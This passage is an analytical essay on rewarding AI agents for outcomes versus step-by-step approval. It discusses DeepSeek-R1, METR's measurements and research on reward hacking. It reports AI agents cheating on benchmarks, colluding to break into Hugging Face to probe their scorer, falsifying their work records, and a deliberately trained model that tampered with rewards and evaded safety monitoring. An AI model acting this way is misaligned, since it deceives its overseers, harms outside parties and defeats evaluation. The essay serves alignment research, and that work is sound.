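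This is usually called process supervision too, but it isn't approval, since nobody has judged the step. The score is an estimate of the action value, with a right answer as the reward:

Human step rating: choose a to maximise δ(s, a)

Computed step rating: choose a to maximise the chance of a good result if the model carries on as usual

An agent that greedily follows the computed ratings pursues the final result, even though its horizon is one step. Suppose that in MONA's coding task, 4 of 16 continuations pass the agent's own tests when it has written thorough ones, and all 16 pass when it has written the same trivial test ten times. The computed ratings are 0.25 and 1, so training reinforces the trivial tests. A person who read both sets would prefer the thorough one. Farquhar and colleagues ranked approval computed this way second from last for safety.

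This hardly matters for school mathematics. It matters more for agents that use tools or deal with people, where researchers are most tempted to use computed ratings. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that in agent tasks it is often unclear whether an individual action is correct, so researchers have to estimate this from eventual outcomes. If "step rewards" help an agent on long tasks, the result may therefore be evidence for better use of outcomes rather than for approval, depending on who or what rated the steps.

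Formal checks can also provide labels. *LeanPRM* takes step labels from Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs, and uses them to train an evaluator that reads ordinary language. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* checks each operation in a program against its declared input and output types. Both methods check steps without waiting for a final result, so they don't reward a step for setting up a later hack. But they can only enforce what someone can state formally, so a check of an email's format would miss an invented deadline.

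### DeepSeek's choice

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that had learned to reason from results alone. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes the training. The researchers started from a base model with 671 billion parameters and skipped the usual stage of imitating human examples, because they suspected that human ways of reasoning would limit what the model could discover. The reward came from fixed rules. A program compared the final answer with the known one or ran the model's code on test cases, and a smaller check confirmed that the reasoning and the answer appeared in the right places.

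For each question, the model wrote 16 responses. The training algorithm compared each response's reward rᵢ with the others:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − the group's average reward) / the group's standard deviation

Suppose 4 of the 16 responses are right, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Leaving aside the formatting check, the right responses get an Aᵢ of about +1.73 and the wrong ones about −0.58. The same Aᵢ applies to the entire response, which could be tens of thousands of tokens long. If the model made three mistakes before finding the right answer, training reinforced those mistakes along with the rest of the response.

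On AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, the share of problems the model solved rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, and to 86.7% with a majority vote over several attempts. The average human competitor scored lower. The model's responses also grew longer, and it began to check its work and go back to try other approaches, though nobody had taught it to. Ngo had said that an approval-giver would need to understand this kind of discovery in advance.

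The output of the first version, R1-Zero, was hard to read and mixed languages. To fix this, the team added a reward for sticking to one language. People preferred the resulting text, but the model's measured performance fell slightly.

DeepSeek had also tried process reward models, and gave three reasons for setting them aside:

- In general reasoning, it is hard to say what counts as one step.
- It is hard to tell whether an intermediate step is correct. Labels from models may not be good enough, and human labelling doesn't scale.
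- A learned evaluator "inevitably leads to reward hacking", and retraining it takes more computing power and complicates the whole process.

They agreed that such models are good at picking the best of several responses, which is how Lightman and colleagues had used them. But in large-scale reinforcement learning, they found the benefit small compared with the extra computation. They gave no figures for these failed attempts, and said the failures don't prove the approach can't work.

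Only the first two reasons are about steps. The third applies to any learned evaluator, and DeepSeek also rejected outcome reward models for reasoning. The company chose a fixed rule over a model's judgement, which is a different choice from a long horizon over a short one. It could use a fixed rule because the correct answers were already known.

DeepSeek also wanted the finished R1 model to be helpful and harmless in ordinary conversation. No such rule could score those qualities, so the team trained reward models for them, which meant rewarding something like approval again. Another language model made the comparisons for helpfulness. The team used these rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of the final training stage, because using them for longer seemed to lead to reward hacking. They regard tasks like writing, which no reliable program can score, as an open problem for their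 method.

R1 improved little on its predecessor at software engineering because, the team explained, each attempt took so long to evaluate that they hadn't done much reinforcement learning on such tasks. Ngo had accepted in 2020 that slow results would limit outcome-based training on very long plans, but with R1 they were already a problem for programming tasks.

DeepSeek also tried to copy AlphaGo more directly, using a value network to guide a tree search over partial answers. The model couldn't keep improving by searching, because text has far more possible continuations than a Go position and the value network was too hard to train.

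A smaller model could acquire much of R1's skill by imitation. A 32-billion-parameter model trained on R1's responses solved 72.6% of the AIME problems, compared with 47.0% for a model of the same size trained with large-scale reinforcement learning. But the responses it imitated came from a planner, as did the Stockfish ratings used to train the chess model.

### How much the comparison isolates

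R1's gains show that rewarding results can produce excellent reasoning when a program can check the answer. DeepSeek published no version of R1 trained with the same effort on human ratings of its reasoning steps, so we can't tell how much worse training on approval would have done. The starting model also mattered a great deal. The team's earlier attempts with models of 7 and 16 billion parameters produced no meaningful gains on AIME.

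A fair test would use the same starting model, tasks and computing power in both conditions, and give the evaluator the same information. Only the rewards that reinforce each action would differ. The MONA experiments come closest, but the researchers chose tasks where the reward was faulty. The 2022 mathematics study used an accurate reward, but its process reward model had started out as an outcome reward model. Lightman and colleagues controlled the data carefully but did not train an agent.

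Rewarding steps also takes much more human labour than rewarding results. People had to read 75,000 solutions to train one good judge of competition mathematics, whereas checking an answer takes almost no work. The gap would be wider in fields where few people understand the steps. The 2022 study gives the example of computer chip design, where an outcome-based method can optimise power consumption and chip area directly, but a process-based one needs experts who know in detail how to lay out a chip.

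Solutions to maths problems are unusually safe to reward by their results. The model only produces text, the program that checks the answer can't be persuaded, and there is little within the model's reach to tamper with. The risk is greater with an agent that works for hours on a computer, because the system that scores it may be on the same network.

### An ability that depends on how one counts

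METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, tried to measure how long a task such an agent can handle. Its "50% time horizon" is the task length, in hours of a skilled person's work, at which a model succeeds in half its attempts. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its software tasks and published the results in June. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same setup. METR counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test or uses a forbidden strategy instead of solving the task. In one case, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

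The estimate depends almost entirely on how METR scores these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| METR discards the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

The highest figure is more than 23 times the lowest, and METR doesn't consider any of the figures a robust measurement. Discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. Counting those attempts as failures may be too harsh, since a model that cheated might have been able to do the task honestly. METR believes, based on other benchmarks and the general trend, that the model's abilities weren't far beyond those of its rivals.

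This makes competitiveness harder to judge than it was for chess. Suppose a developer trained a second version of the model on approval, and it completed 10-hour tasks honestly half the time. It would look nearly as capable as the original by the 11.3-hour figure and far less capable by the 270-hour figure, though most of the second gap might be cheating that nobody wants. The people running a benchmark can't use its scores to work out how much training on approval reduces capability unless they can tell capability from cheating.

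The wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so the rates METR found may differ under other instructions. OpenAI had a legal right to review METR's post before publication, although METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result.

METR was somewhat reassured that the model misbehaved so openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse behaviour. Its confidence rested partly on OpenAI having avoided training the model on how its written reasoning looked. Such training would have given the model an incentive to hide its intentions. METR would be more worried by a successor that seemed much better behaved, because that model might only have learned to escape detection. Farquhar and colleagues made a similar argument about penalising an agent whenever a monitor raises an alarm.

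### Agents that went looking for their scorer

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on a cybersecurity benchmark broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI let three outside researchers, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, spend six days in its offices investigating. Their report is Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

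OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Around 700 joined the attack. Many had received impossible tasks by mistake, and they worked together on a general way to make the automatic scorer pass them anyway.

The agents could soon produce the answers that the benchmark asked for. They held back because they believed the scorer would also read the record of their work to see whether they had reached the answer in the intended way. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the attack seemed to be aimed mainly at learning how the scorer worked, and less at stealing answers.

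The agents were attempting a multi-step hack that included tampering. If similar behaviour came up during training, training with a long horizon could reinforce investigating the scorer as well as the eventual pass. Myopic training on approval would reinforce the behaviour only if an evaluator approved of it at the time, and few evaluators would approve of breaking into another company.

However, the scorer did not check the agents' work as they imagined. Because they thought an evaluator was judging their methods, they looked for ways to falsify the evidence, which suggests that judging the process may not remove the motive to cheat. At least a fifth of the agents in the investigators' sample showed clear interest in altering their own records, and about 7% of the records that the investigators checked contained some successful falsification, all of it minor. A process rating is only as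 reliable as the record it is based on. Rating an action before the agent carries it out, as Christiano wanted, avoids relying on the agent's record of what it did, though the agent still writes the proposal.

The agents' written reasoning about falsification was always about fooling the automatic scorer, never people. Some agents took risks that were likely to make them fail their own task because the result would help the others, so they were not simply maximising their own scores. Ordinary training on an agent's own results gives it no obvious reason to do that. Wijk and colleagues describe a general inclination to help other agents, and report that agents recognised the attack as unethical and joined anyway.

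The incident is not a direct test of outcome-based training. The agents were being evaluated, so no reward was shaping their behaviour at the time, and whatever drove them came from earlier training that the three investigators didn't examine. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants future investigators to find out whether such misbehaviour can be traced to particular reinforcement learning runs.

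### A model trained on faulty tasks

Researchers at Anthropic tested one possible cause. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a large model from the company's Opus class with reinforcement learning on 80 of Anthropic's own training environments that they knew were open to reward hacking. They wanted to approximate what a normal training run might produce if the company made no serious effort to prevent hacking.

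The model learned to hack, and its behaviour got worse in other settings too. In simulations based on recent incidents, including the one at Hugging Face, it attacked outside systems to get an answer key, even after it had described those systems as real. It was willing to tamper with its own reward, repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring, and gave dangerous advice about biological weapons when this seemed likely to satisfy a grader. Its written reasoning showed a strong desire to satisfy the grader. Before this training, the model never made an unauthorised attack.

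In tests with no obvious grader, or where misbehaving wouldn't have earned a high reward, the model seemed well behaved. Qi and colleagues found no sign that it sought reward beyond the current episode or tried to preserve itself. This suggests that the length of the episode can shape the goals a model learns, which would favour training with short horizons. But the evidence is weak. One of the researchers says that ordinary behavioural tests barely reveal that anything is wrong with this model, so they could also miss a longer-range goal.

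Turner had accepted that some agents might value reward, and this one apparently did. If a model can learn to pursue the score for an episode, a model trained on approval might learn to pursue the approval for each step. Such a model would still have a reason to deceive its evaluator about the current step, though not to spend days investigating her.

The before-and-after comparison supports the researchers' tentative conclusion that reward hacking in training is a plausible contributor to the recent incidents, but it can't fully separate the effect of faulty rewards from the effect of much more reinforcement learning. To separate them, the researchers would need to train the same model for as long on repaired versions of the 80 environments. They could test the case for approval directly by training another copy on the faulty versions, with a person or a learned evaluator approving each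 step and no credit for later results. This would also show how much real ability the model loses.
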